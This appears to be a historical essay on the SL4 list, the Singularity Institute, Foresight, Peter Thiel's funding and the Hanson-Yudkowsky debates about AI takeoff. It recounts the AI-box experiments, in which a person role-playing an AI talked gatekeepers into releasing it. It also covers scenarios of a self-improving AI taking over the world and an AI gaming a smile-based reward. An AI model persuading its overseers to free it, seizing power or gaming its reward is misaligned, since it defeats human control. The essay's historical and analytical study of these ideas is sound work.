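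SL4 stands for Shock Level 4, the top level mentioned here on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future a person can contemplate calmly. Level 0 was the technology of ordinary life, and level 4 included the Singularity and minds vastly beyond ours. Nanotechnology was at level 3, so the list's name placed its members one level past the Foresight programme. Yudkowsky explained in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale was supposed to measure what no longer shocked you, regardless of what you knew about. Someone at level 2 could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He admitted that almost everyone instead used the scale to describe what fascinated them.

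The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* recommended the scale to members as a tool for spreading ideas, with the caveat that no level was the correct one. Its rule of thumb was that levels below your own seem boring and levels above it look flaky. This is useful for understanding an audience but a poor guide to truth, because a claim can also look flaky when it's wrong. People who have learned to read doubt as a sign of a low shock level will find such errors harder to notice.

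Yudkowsky moderated the list to keep it on topic. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) warned newcomers that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and was meant more for advanced topics than for repeating the basics. The chat, SL4's first live one, took place in February 2002 on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. One early member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, recounts finding the Extropians in the late 1990s ("pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved") and following Yudkowsky to the new list, where the main subject was artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any kind of thinking people can.

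### Sudden or gradual

Members of SL4 argued a good deal about how fast a self-improving AI would improve. In a "hard takeoff", an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, perhaps in weeks. In a "soft takeoff", the change is gradual enough for people to react.

In February 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, divided self-modification into levels. A human brain can change its knowledge and habits of thought but not its underlying learning machinery. An imaginary better brain could adjust its own neurons, and a still better one could replace them with something else. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Seed AI milestones*, answered that the important line ran between the ordinary brain and the other two. People add to their culture without changing their brains, and evolution produced humans without any improvement in the process of mutation and selection. Both culture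 and evolution grew roughly exponentially, with a process of fixed power building on a growing stock of earlier improvements. He called this weak self-improvement and concluded that nobody could safely extend those curves to a mind that improves its own ability to make improvements.

Yudkowsky's argument showed that a hard takeoff was possible but not that it was likely, as a simple equation he didn't use makes clear. Let *x* be an AI's ability and suppose it grows at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*a*, where *k* is a constant. If *a* is 1, ability grows exponentially, as in his two historical cases. If *a* is 2, growth accelerates so quickly that *x* becomes infinite at a finite time, so real limits would have to stop it. If *a* is ½, later improvements are harder to find and ability soon grows roughly as the square of the elapsed time. Nobody can infer from history the value of *a* for a machine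 that hasn't been built. Yudkowsky did say that early growth might be slower than exponential.

The disagreement had consequences for policy. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, of the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin, attacked the institute's approach on the list. Goertzel suggested that the quarrel was mostly about speed, since regulation and peer review help only if there is time for them. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff himself and didn't find that reassuring. Hibbard replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that real machine intelligence was decades off and that the Singularity would come years or decades after that. He thought no project had made headway on connecting words to experience. A program can't reason intelligently about horses unless the word "horse" is connected to the sight, sound and smell of one.

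Hibbard saw three choices: ban AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought a ban was impossible and that unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. One objection was that regulation would hinder honest projects and let an outlaw win. He answered that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could pay for something on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Another objection, which came from the nanotechnologists, was that an outlaw AI might make gray goo. Hibbard accepted that it might, but judged the extra risk smaller than that of leaving AI alone.

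The weak point in Hibbard's position was his own safety scheme, which would reward the AI for human happiness, as a program would recognise it in faces, voices and posture. Yudkowsky later objected in print that a powerful machine rewarded for recognising smiles might mass-produce tiny images of smiling faces without involving any people.

A similar argument took place at Foresight itself. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), Yudkowsky recalled a session that Ray Kurzweil led at a recent gathering. Kurzweil, another Senior Associate, forecast the future from smooth curves of technological growth. Yudkowsky asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue. Yudkowsky found this bizarre and decided that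 what Kurzweil called the Singularity was just ordinary progress.

Kurzweil's answer is less odd than it sounds, because engineers already use each generation of computers to design the next, so the curve already includes some acceleration. But for the old pace to continue, AI would have to help by exactly the right amount. According to Yudkowsky, whose unfriendly account is the only one used here, Kurzweil gave no reason why it would.

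Yudkowsky's own forecasts were inaccurate. In *When Singularity?* (January 2002), he predicted that the Singularity would occur between 2005 and 2020, most likely between 2008 and 2015.

### Why a clever machine need not be a good one

In the January 2000 plan, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to improve itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next". He later explained that he was willing to let the AI decide because he assumed that a mind much smarter than ours would also know better than we do what is right. If that were true, the builders would only need to build it quickly.

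Yudkowsky described his earlier mistakes in a series of essays in 2008, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He had begun working on how to give an AI a morality as a precaution, in case his theory was wrong, and that work gradually led him to abandon the theory. Timelines places the change between 2000 and 2003, and the papers from those years are consistent with a gradual shift. He touched on Friendly AI in his September 2000 talk at Foresight, and the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". He was thus using the term nearly from the start, but over time he came to believe that more depended on making AI Friendly.

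By June 2001 Yudkowsky had come about halfway. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity" (Yudkowsky, 2001). He argued that the builders couldn't rely on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such tricks would fail once it became smart enough, and that they should assume they couldn't contain it by force.

He also rejected a fixed list of rules, because a rule written in advance may rest on a mistake. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about the facts. A Friendly traffic controller needs to have that aim, so that it can find out which side is safer and send the cars there.

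Yudkowsky wanted more than that from a perfect Friendly AI. It would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was, and if somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, it would rebuild itself accordingly. He kept much of his old confidence and still hoped that the machine would grow wiser than its makers, but he now thought they had to give it a starting point.

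Yudkowsky later relied on the argument about the pacifist and the pill, and concluded that the goals of the first mind to improve itself may determine the future of intelligence that comes from Earth. He had also stopped assuming that more intelligence brings better goals. Hibbard made the same point in the 2003 thread, writing "Values and intelligence are independent", though he meant it as a defence of his happiness scheme.

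A philosopher could still object that there are moral facts, and that a mind which understood them would want to act on them. Agreeing that moral facts exist wouldn't settle the dispute, which depends mainly on whether seeing that something is wrong can motivate a mind that doesn't already care.

Yudkowsky also tested the assumption that people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. In March 2002 he played the AI in a typed conversation with a volunteer, Nathan Russell, who played the gatekeeper deciding whether to let it out. Russell let it out, as did a second gatekeeper that July and a third in August 2005. Peter Voss had worried at the May 2000 gathering that an AI might win by persuasion, and here an ordinary human had done it three times in a row. The evidence is slight, though, because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret. Nobody can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether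 it would work on someone with more at stake.

By 2004 the institute had put conditions on its first aim. Tyler Emerson, its new executive director, wrote in its first bulletin that it would start no project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proof that the result would be good for all of humanity. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, still described a seed AI as the centrepiece of its work, advertised for programmers, and reported that the design was close to completion. The theory of Friendliness was holding it up. The institute had two confirmed members for its development team and was looking for $10,000 in matching money towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky.

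### People in both places

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins are the firmest links between the two institutes. Both men had dealings with Foresight while they were setting up the Singularity Institute. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Drexler, identified as chairman of the Foresight Institute, for starting to fill in one of the largest blanks in humanity's picture of its future. An endorsement takes little effort, but it shows that the founder of the nanotechnology movement had noticed Yudkowsky's project and wanted others to notice it too.

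Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute became an adviser to the Singularity Institute. Her Foresight biography mentions the role, and *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article, lists her alongside Nick Bostrom, Peter Thiel and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. Neither source gives the date she started.

The evidence of a link to Foresight is weaker for two other people who are often mentioned, Michael Anissimov and Michael Vassar. Anissimov became the Singularity Institute's advocacy director in April 2004. Emerson introduced him as an active volunteer for the past two years and one of the more prominent voices in the Singularity community, and mentioned no work for Foresight. Vassar announced himself as the institute's president in February 2009 and left in 2012 to found a medical advice company. Both men came from the same wider circle of transhumanists,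 but neither appointment in itself documents a link to Foresight.

Goertzel's case shows how small that circle was. He had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, and co-edited the collection for which Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). In 2007 the institute made him its director of research, and he led its part in OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. He stepped down in 2010, after the institute lost interest in the project.

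### Does the ancestry count against the argument?

Some critics think that the fear of runaway AI inherited this milieu's faults. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made this case most broadly in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and four related movements. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle's values to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that talk of "safety" helps companies escape responsibility for harm they are already doing. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that space colonies, immortality and all-powerful AI belong to one faith in salvation through technology, and that much of it is bad science.

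Neither work is mainly about Foresight, but the early messages on these lists give the charge some support. *Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, August 1999) described the end of the human era as needing a planetary computer network, some seed AI code and a laboratory left connected to the Internet at Zyvex, the company trying to build Drexler's assembler. Two years later *The Dazzle Effect*, a message to the Extropians, predicted that an AI of human ability would reach superintelligence and nanotechnology within a couple of weeks. In these scenarios, molecular machines set the deadline and gave a program with no body the means to remake the world overnight. If assemblers are impossible, or merely hard to build, both the deadline and the means become less plausible.

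An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Astrologers' records of the planets' positions, for example, were useful even though they were made for astrology. Some of the ideas also came from elsewhere. I. J. Good, the British mathematician whom Yudkowsky credits with the term "intelligence explosion", published the argument in 1965, when Drexler was a child. The claim that a clever machine may have bad goals didn't come from nanotechnology either. Yudkowsky arrived at it by giving up a view that was popular among his friends.

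Where a belief came from does affect how much weight to give the number of people who hold it. If fifty people expect a sudden takeoff because they read the same books and went to the same weekend gatherings, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. It is better to check each step of the argument separately and see which ones depend on nanotechnology. Without assemblers, an AI would have to rely on persuasion, hacking and factories that people already run. This would be slower, so events would probably be closer to Hibbard's scenario, with years to notice trouble and regulate, but the AI's goals would be no better.

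The charge about values needs a separate answer, because people can be right that AI is dangerous and still be poor judges of what a safe AI should do. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's quick summary of Friendliness included eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Readers who have the history of eugenics in mind will be troubled by the word "stupidity". He meant the summary for people, not as an instruction to a machine, and "involuntary" may be meant to apply to the whole list. But he was 21, and he had tried the summary mostly on people who were already comfortable with such language.

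## Peter Thiel's money and introductions

In 2004 the Singularity Institute could barely pay Yudkowsky, but within two years it had a rich supporter in Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal in 1998 and made tens of millions of dollars after eBay bought it in 2002. Thiel and Yudkowsky had been on Foresight's programme for the same Sunday in September 2000, but Thiel's subject was money, which is probably why Foresight invited him. In *'Technology Is at the Center'*, a September 2007 interview in Reason, he still described PayPal as an attempt to loosen governments' control over the money in people's wallets.

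Thiel told the Oxford Union in January 2023 that he had started "getting involved in all these things" twenty years earlier, according to the transcript in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). That puts the start at about 2003, well after the Foresight gathering and before his first recorded gift. It is less clear who brought him in. Timelines credits Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, with recruiting him as a donor. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Thiel lived, in February 2005, and the first gift came at the end of that year. The two men may well have met at a Foresight event, in 2000 or later, but the programme alone doesn't establish it.

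### Matching gifts

From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, Thiel matched other people's donations to the institute up to $100,000, and the fundraiser reached that limit. He joined the board of advisers on 13 February.

A matching gift doubles each outside donation, up to a limit and until a deadline, which gives supporters a reason to donate now. American tax law gives charities another reason to seek small donors. A public charity normally has to get about a third of its support from the general public, and only a small part of a large gift from one person counts towards that third. An institute that depended on Thiel therefore needed many other donors to keep accepting his money.

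The institute ran a larger challenge in May 2007, for $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) named Thiel as its backer. But the appeal quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) thanked "matching fund donors" in the plural, so he was probably not the only one. With the announcement, the institute released a ten-minute video of interviews with Foresight's Christine Peterson and others.

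Thiel gave his reasons in the 2007 interview. He wanted to fund causes that would benefit everybody but that no market would pay for, because the benefits were spread thinly or were 20 to 40 years away. Companies couldn't wait that long, and he thought governments and universities avoided anything too unconventional. He called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He declined to put a probability on the Singularity, and thought it might come from computers, biotechnology or nanotechnology. He said that if Moore's Law stopped tomorrow, hopes for AI might be put off by centuries.

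AI was not Thiel's largest cause. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million in matching funds to the Methuselah Foundation for research on ageing, 35 times what he had offered the Singularity Institute a few months earlier.

He also wanted technology to move faster. When his interviewer, Ronald Bailey, asked about Bill Joy's call to relinquish AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, Thiel called it "not even wrong". He argued that if virtuous people gave up these technologies, worse people would develop them, and only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone. He said free countries should therefore "hit the accelerator really hard". Drexler had made much the same argument against a ban on assemblers in 1986. Thiel could have picked it up at Foresight, but libertarians make this argument about many things, and he may have reached it on his own.

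### The Singularity Summits

The institute held the first of its conferences, the Singularity Summits, at Stanford on 13 May 2006, three months after Thiel became an adviser. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the SL4 list and warned that seats were filling quickly. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program co-hosted the event, which gave a six-year-old institute with a handful of staff a respectable venue.

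The second Summit ran for two days in September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, wrote that the organisers had kept the price at $50 to draw a large crowd, when such an event would normally cost hundreds. The ticket included two lunches and a reception. The launch party was at Thiel's townhouse, where Bailey counted perhaps a hundred guests.

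The Summits brought in little money directly, and by early 2011 they were running at a slight profit. They were more useful for bringing together researchers, enthusiasts and investors, some of whom then gathered in Thiel's living room. At the 2009 Summit in New York, Thiel sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, who researches ageing. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine that covered the event, Thiel said that once he found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

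The best figures for the size of his support come from February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed members of the institute's staff. They told him it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. That was 36 to 50 percent of its income. The four full-time salaries listed, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky, came to $226,000, so Thiel's money would have covered all of them. The staff gave these figures as rough estimates in conversation, but the institute's gross receipts for 2009, $631,794, fall in the same range.

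The institute's staff also cited Thiel to reassure other donors. Karnofsky accepted that a badly designed AI could threaten humanity's existence, but doubted that the institute's team could do anything about it. He observed that many impressive people spoke at the Summits but few endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff replied that their two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

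Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and was still unpersuaded. He was more interested in Tallinn, who had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and had found none. He was probably right to distinguish between them, because Thiel's backing showed that a successful investor thought the problem important and neglected, while Tallinn had looked for reasons to doubt it.

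### The same donors for both institutes

In December 2010 the Foresight Institute and the Singularity Institute asked the same wealthy guests for money on the same evening. Thiel's foundation had invited eight organisations to the Palace of Fine Arts to give talks of about five minutes each. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* lists the other six as Humanity Plus, the Santa Fe Institute, the Seasteading Institute, the SENS Foundation, Singularity University and the X Prize Foundation.

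Thiel promised to match whatever the guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. Xconomy's reporter guessed that 200 people had come and that Thiel might therefore owe as much as $1.6 million, or $200,000 to each organisation. He would owe that much only if every guest gave every organisation the maximum, so the actual amount may have been far lower.

Thiel defended odd causes that evening. He distinguished "extensive" technology, which copies what already works, from "intensive" technology, which makes the best things dramatically better. He said anything nobody had done before was bound to look weird.

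Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* reprints a newspaper report that Thiel had donated to Foresight as well, without saying how much. Peterson, then Foresight's president, praised donors with a long time horizon who could do without "the emotional satisfaction of a near-term payoff". She was offering them nanotechnology. A decade after Foresight had put Yudkowsky on its programme, Thiel was supporting both Foresight and Yudkowsky's institute, but only Yudkowsky's institute was asking for money to work on AI.

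Two weeks later the Singularity Institute opened another matching drive, this time for $125,000. The matching donors were Tallinn and Edwin Evans.

### From the 2010 Summit to DeepMind

Thiel's most consequential introduction came to his own business through the institute's conference. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI. Hassabis wanted Thiel to invest.

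The Summit took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. A news report reposted on Coggle, a site for sharing diagrams, says that Hassabis met Thiel at Thiel's California mansion later that month. Hassabis told The Sunday Times that he had "literally one minute" with Thiel and had spent months thinking about how to use it. He decided to talk about chess instead of his company.

Business Insider, drawing on The New York Times, reports that Hassabis told Thiel the best chess players understand the particular strengths of the bishop and the knight, though players give both pieces the same value. The remark suited Thiel, who had been a nationally ranked player as an undergraduate. He agreed to meet Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million.

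The accounts differ slightly. Hassabis spent "months" preparing in one and a year in the other, and LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, places the meeting at the conference itself. The versions are easy to reconcile, because a party at Thiel's house had launched the 2007 Summit, so a conference and a party belonged to the same weekend. In all of them, Thiel's money followed the meeting.

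Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for around $600 million. By then Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, owned more shares in it than the company's founders did.

The institute's leaders are unlikely to have seen this as their main achievement. Six months after the party, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that publishing anything generally useful for building a human-level AI could be dangerous and work against their mission. Yet the Summit had just helped DeepMind, which was trying to build one, find funding. Whether that made the world safer depends on how careful DeepMind was compared with whoever would otherwise have led the field, and the institute had no say in that after DeepMind's founders met the investor.

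### What Thiel thought he was paying for

Timelines describes Thiel and his foundation as important funders of the institute until 2015, the year he remembers losing faith in it. In the Oxford talk, he said he had supported an "accelerationist utopian" project whose members wanted faster progress and meant to be a little careful along the way. When he got back in touch around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI. He said the institute had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and had moved from transhumanism to something Luddite.

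He was partly right about the change. Until 2006 the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as creating a Friendly AI. In 2007 "create" became "develop", in 2010 the aim became "the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI, and from 2013 it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact. The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following month, and turned to mathematical research. Its workshops at the time were on logic and probability, which does not fit the comparison to Burning Man.

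Thiel's account of where it started is less accurate. In 2004, more than a year before his first gift, the institute had promised not to start any dangerous project without proof of safety. The 2007 appeal described powerful AI as "the opportunity and the risk". Thiel can't have missed this, since he said in 2007 that he wanted to make sure technology's path was positive. He seems to have treated the warnings as minor caveats to an optimistic plan, while Yudkowsky increasingly thought they mattered most.

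For Thiel, the final proof was Yudkowsky's April 2022 post announcing a strategy of "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests, and that people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel read part of the post aloud at Oxford. He had made the same complaint on 4 November 2022 at a conference on academic freedom, where the programme listed his talk as "The End of the Future" (Stanford, 2022).

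He then widened the attack to the movements around MIRI. These were the rationalists, who had gathered around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In February 2024, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he compared both to Calvinists, who in his view distrust human reason too much to think for themselves. Later he spoke of the Antichrist, whom he expects to promise peace and safety while bringing in a world government that ends progress. *EA as Antichrist*, a post that explains this view without endorsing it, concludes that effective altruists fit the description because they want to slow AI down and regulate it.

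Thiel's religious language obscures an argument he was already making against Joy in 2007. A worldwide halt to AI would need a worldwide enforcer, and he fears the enforcer more than the technology. That would be a serious drawback even if Yudkowsky were right about the danger, but it doesn't bear on whether a superintelligence would have good goals. In the discussion of *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a reader complained that Thiel had offered no argument against the risk itself.

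Much of the disagreement is about how much AI will matter. Thiel has put it at roughly the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, which would come nowhere near justifying a global regulator. Yudkowsky has in mind a machine that outthinks everybody, which would make such a regulator worth considering even with severe drawbacks.

In August 2024 Thiel told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he disliked the effective altruists and the Luddites, but that "this time around they are winning the arguments". According to the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he expected governments to regulate or outlaw AI as they had so much else. He added that he would probably want to become a Luddite too if Silicon Valley's best story was that people would go the way of horses.

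### Without Thiel, and without Foresight

The institute would probably have survived without Thiel, because it had already lasted five years, but it would have been poorer, particularly between 2006 and 2010, before Tallinn appeared. In those years Yudkowsky wrote the essays on rationality that became the core of LessWrong, and the institute recruited many of its visiting fellows through that site. From 2010 he also published a Harry Potter novel about scientific thinking, which first led several of the institute's larger donors to it. Money would have come eventually, but some of it came through writing that Yudkowsky did while Thiel was helping to fund the institute, and he might have written much less if he had had an ordinary job.

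How much DeepMind needed Thiel is harder to judge. It later found other investors, including Tallinn's fund. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn explained that the fund had joined the second and third rounds, not the first, and ended up with about 1 percent. But early investors often reassure later ones. Hassabis had prepared for months to get a minute with Thiel, which suggests that few others were willing to back general AI in 2010. Without Thiel, DeepMind would probably still have started, but later or smaller.

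Very little of this depended on Foresight. Thiel gave directly to Yudkowsky's institute, which ran the Summits itself, and Hassabis met Thiel through a Summit. Foresight may have contributed at the very beginning, as a place where Thiel and Yudkowsky could have heard of each other. But Thiel would probably have come across the institute anyway, because he knew technologists interested in life extension and radical futures, and by 2005 the institute was looking for donors in the same region. An introduction through Foresight might have brought his first gift forward by a year or two. That could still have mattered, because if he had started giving much later, there might have been no Summit party for Hassabis to attend in August 2010.

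## Robin Hanson and J. Storrs Hall, who doubted a sudden takeover

In his warnings, Yudkowsky assumed that one self-improving AI could pull far ahead before anyone else had time to respond. Robin Hanson and J. Storrs Hall, both from Foresight's circle, expected very capable machines but doubted this. Hanson argued that progress comes from too many places for a single project to outpace the rest of the world. Hall, a computer scientist who later served as Foresight's president, thought a self-improving AI would gain more by trading with others than by working alone. Foresight put both on its programme in May 2000.

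Hanson had been writing for Foresight for ten years by then. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists two articles for the institute's newsletter, one from 1990 on using markets to make forecasts and one from 1991 rejecting the physicist Roger Penrose's case against AI. In 1994 he and Drexler argued by email, and the magazine *Extropy* published the exchange. Hanson doubted that nanotechnology would arrive as suddenly as Drexler feared, and he also feared attempts to solve politics by building tiny robots to rule everyone. He had spent nine years writing AI software, according to a research proposal on Open Philanthropy's website.

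Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists Robin Hanson for three sessions, two on economic growth and one on "idea futures", his scheme for betting markets on scientific questions. Such a market would suit the dispute over takeoff because people would have to bet according to how confident they were, although anyone who correctly bet on a hostile takeover would have trouble collecting the winnings.

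### The 1998 argument about the Singularity

In 1998 Hanson tried to get people to examine Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity critically. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including Drexler, Minsky and I. J. Good. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list.

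In his own comment, Hanson disputed two claims. One was that smarter minds would build still smarter ones, faster and faster. He thought people who believed this were picturing an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 percent smarter. If each improvement is equally hard, each takes less time than the last, and intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. But Hanson argued that a sensible engineer makes the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and later years of study add less. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over a century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made chip designers much more productive without speeding up Moore's Law, because chips had become harder to design.

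The other claim was that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and can follow most things if someone explains them in enough detail. He complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking further, and asked Vinge to rebuke his fans for using it that way.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument. His intuition still favoured unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He thought a superhuman might have a conscious mind not much deeper than ours, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer.

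Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19, defended a fast transition most fiercely. Hanson replied that if half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, so progress must depend on many small insights that take years to pick up. He added that growth rates have jumped suddenly in the past, but levels have not. Cro-Magnons may have appeared quickly, but their numbers didn't grow a hundredfold in a few years.

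Yudkowsky answered the same day by writing out the page. He summarized five successes in AI in one sentence each, and pointed out that the central idea of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. This partly supports Hanson's point, since those years are the experience Hanson meant. Yudkowsky's better argument, which he repeated on SL4 in 2002, was about feedback. He thought neither evolution nor economic history could be used to predict the path of an AI that improves its own ability to improve.

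Later that month Hanson offered a small model in which an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each one that works makes it 10 percent better. It tries the most promising ideas first, so over time it has to go through more ideas to find a good one, and the good ones take more work. Hanson put no number on the extra work. Let *g* be the factor by which the work grows from one improvement to the next. If a 10 percent better AI also works 10 percent faster, each step takes *g*/1.1 times as long as the one before. If *g* is 1, the work stays the same, and infinitely many steps fit into 11 times the length of the first. If *g* is 1.1, every step takes equally long and ability grows exponentially. If *g* is 1.2, each step takes about 9 percent longer than the last, and growth keeps slowing.

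Yudkowsky wrote that this was the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. He agreed that any one version of an AI would improve quickly and then level off, but said the important question was whether it first reached a higher level of intelligence, with new ideas to try. He imagined a climber whose arms grow a little on each rung of a ladder. If they grow enough to reach the next rung, the climber can go to the top. If not, the climber hangs there until a programmer gives it a boost. The disagreement then depended on how far apart the rungs are, which neither man could measure.

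### Why one group can't easily grow alone

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) combined his doubts about nanotechnology and AI into a single argument. Our cells make most of what they need, and for most of history people lived in small tribes that did the same. Hanson suspected that futurists still imagined a future of autarky, or self-sufficiency, and forgot that a worldwide division of labour had made people rich. He thanked several readers for comments, including Greg Burch, who had attended a Foresight workshop on safe nanotechnology that February, and Chris Hibbert, who would later help with Hanson's idea futures session.

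Hanson used Drexler's nanofactory as one of his examples. Manufacturing made up about 15 percent of the economy, and manufacturing equipment about 5 percent. Controlling atoms would directly make only the equipment cheaper. For one box to make everything cheaply, someone would also have to automate the whole process, including quality control and error recovery, which would require AI far beyond any that existed.

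His other example was the "local singularity", in which a small group makes a discovery that helps it make more discoveries until it can take over the world. This requires a very powerful technology that a few researchers can keep improving without advances elsewhere, and Hanson knew of no such technology. Chip designers, for instance, face harder problems every year, and they keep solving them because a richer world can spend more on the work.

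Hanson thought economic growth could speed up sharply, but he expected the world's economies to speed up together. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years between farming and industry, and every fifteen years since. If another change shortened the doubling time by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to three months.

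Hanson's essay explains why futurists might exaggerate self-sufficiency, but it doesn't show that a particular machine can't be self-sufficient. He granted that self-sufficiency was physically possible and asked whether anyone would choose it, since isolated groups are poorer. A group or an AI that wanted to take over the world might accept being poorer.

Hanson made the same complaint about Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance*. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he praised Drexler as a hero for showing what physical law allows, but objected that Drexler gave no reason to expect nanotechnology to arrive suddenly. He argued that jet planes can circle the world quickly, but that never meant the first country with any industry could conquer everyone. He guessed that nanotechnology was 10 to 30 percent of the way there and had one to three centuries to go.

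### The 2008 debate

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "go foom". MIRI published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. Most critics disputed the speed, but Yudkowsky observed that Hanson mainly disputed that the rapid improvement would happen in one place.

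Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks an investor for money. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Doug Engelbart, who was on Foresight's programme in May 2000. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few groups have ever had such a lead, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need a few large insights and thousands of small ones, which come from a large community of builders and users.

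Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools made it easier to cut and paste text, but the hard thinking still took place in brains that nobody could redesign. A team also gets most of its progress from outside. If it makes only 1 percent of the advances it uses, becoming 50 percent better at making them speeds up its progress by just half a percent. But Yudkowsky wrote that if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, there might have been "a situation on our hands".

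An AI could be in that position if its programmers asked it to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories, and it used such a method itself. If it succeeded, it could install the new method and think better about the next problem. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones on average and grows if each leads to 1.0006. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about a four-hundredth of its original size and the second has grown about four-hundredfold. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall, as Eurisko had, or to take off, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

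His evidence was human evolution. Natural selection makes blind changes, yet it turned chimpanzee-like brains into human ones without any sign that improvements were getting harder to find. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. This is decent evidence against a barrier below human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about what lies above it or how easily a mind can improve its own design.

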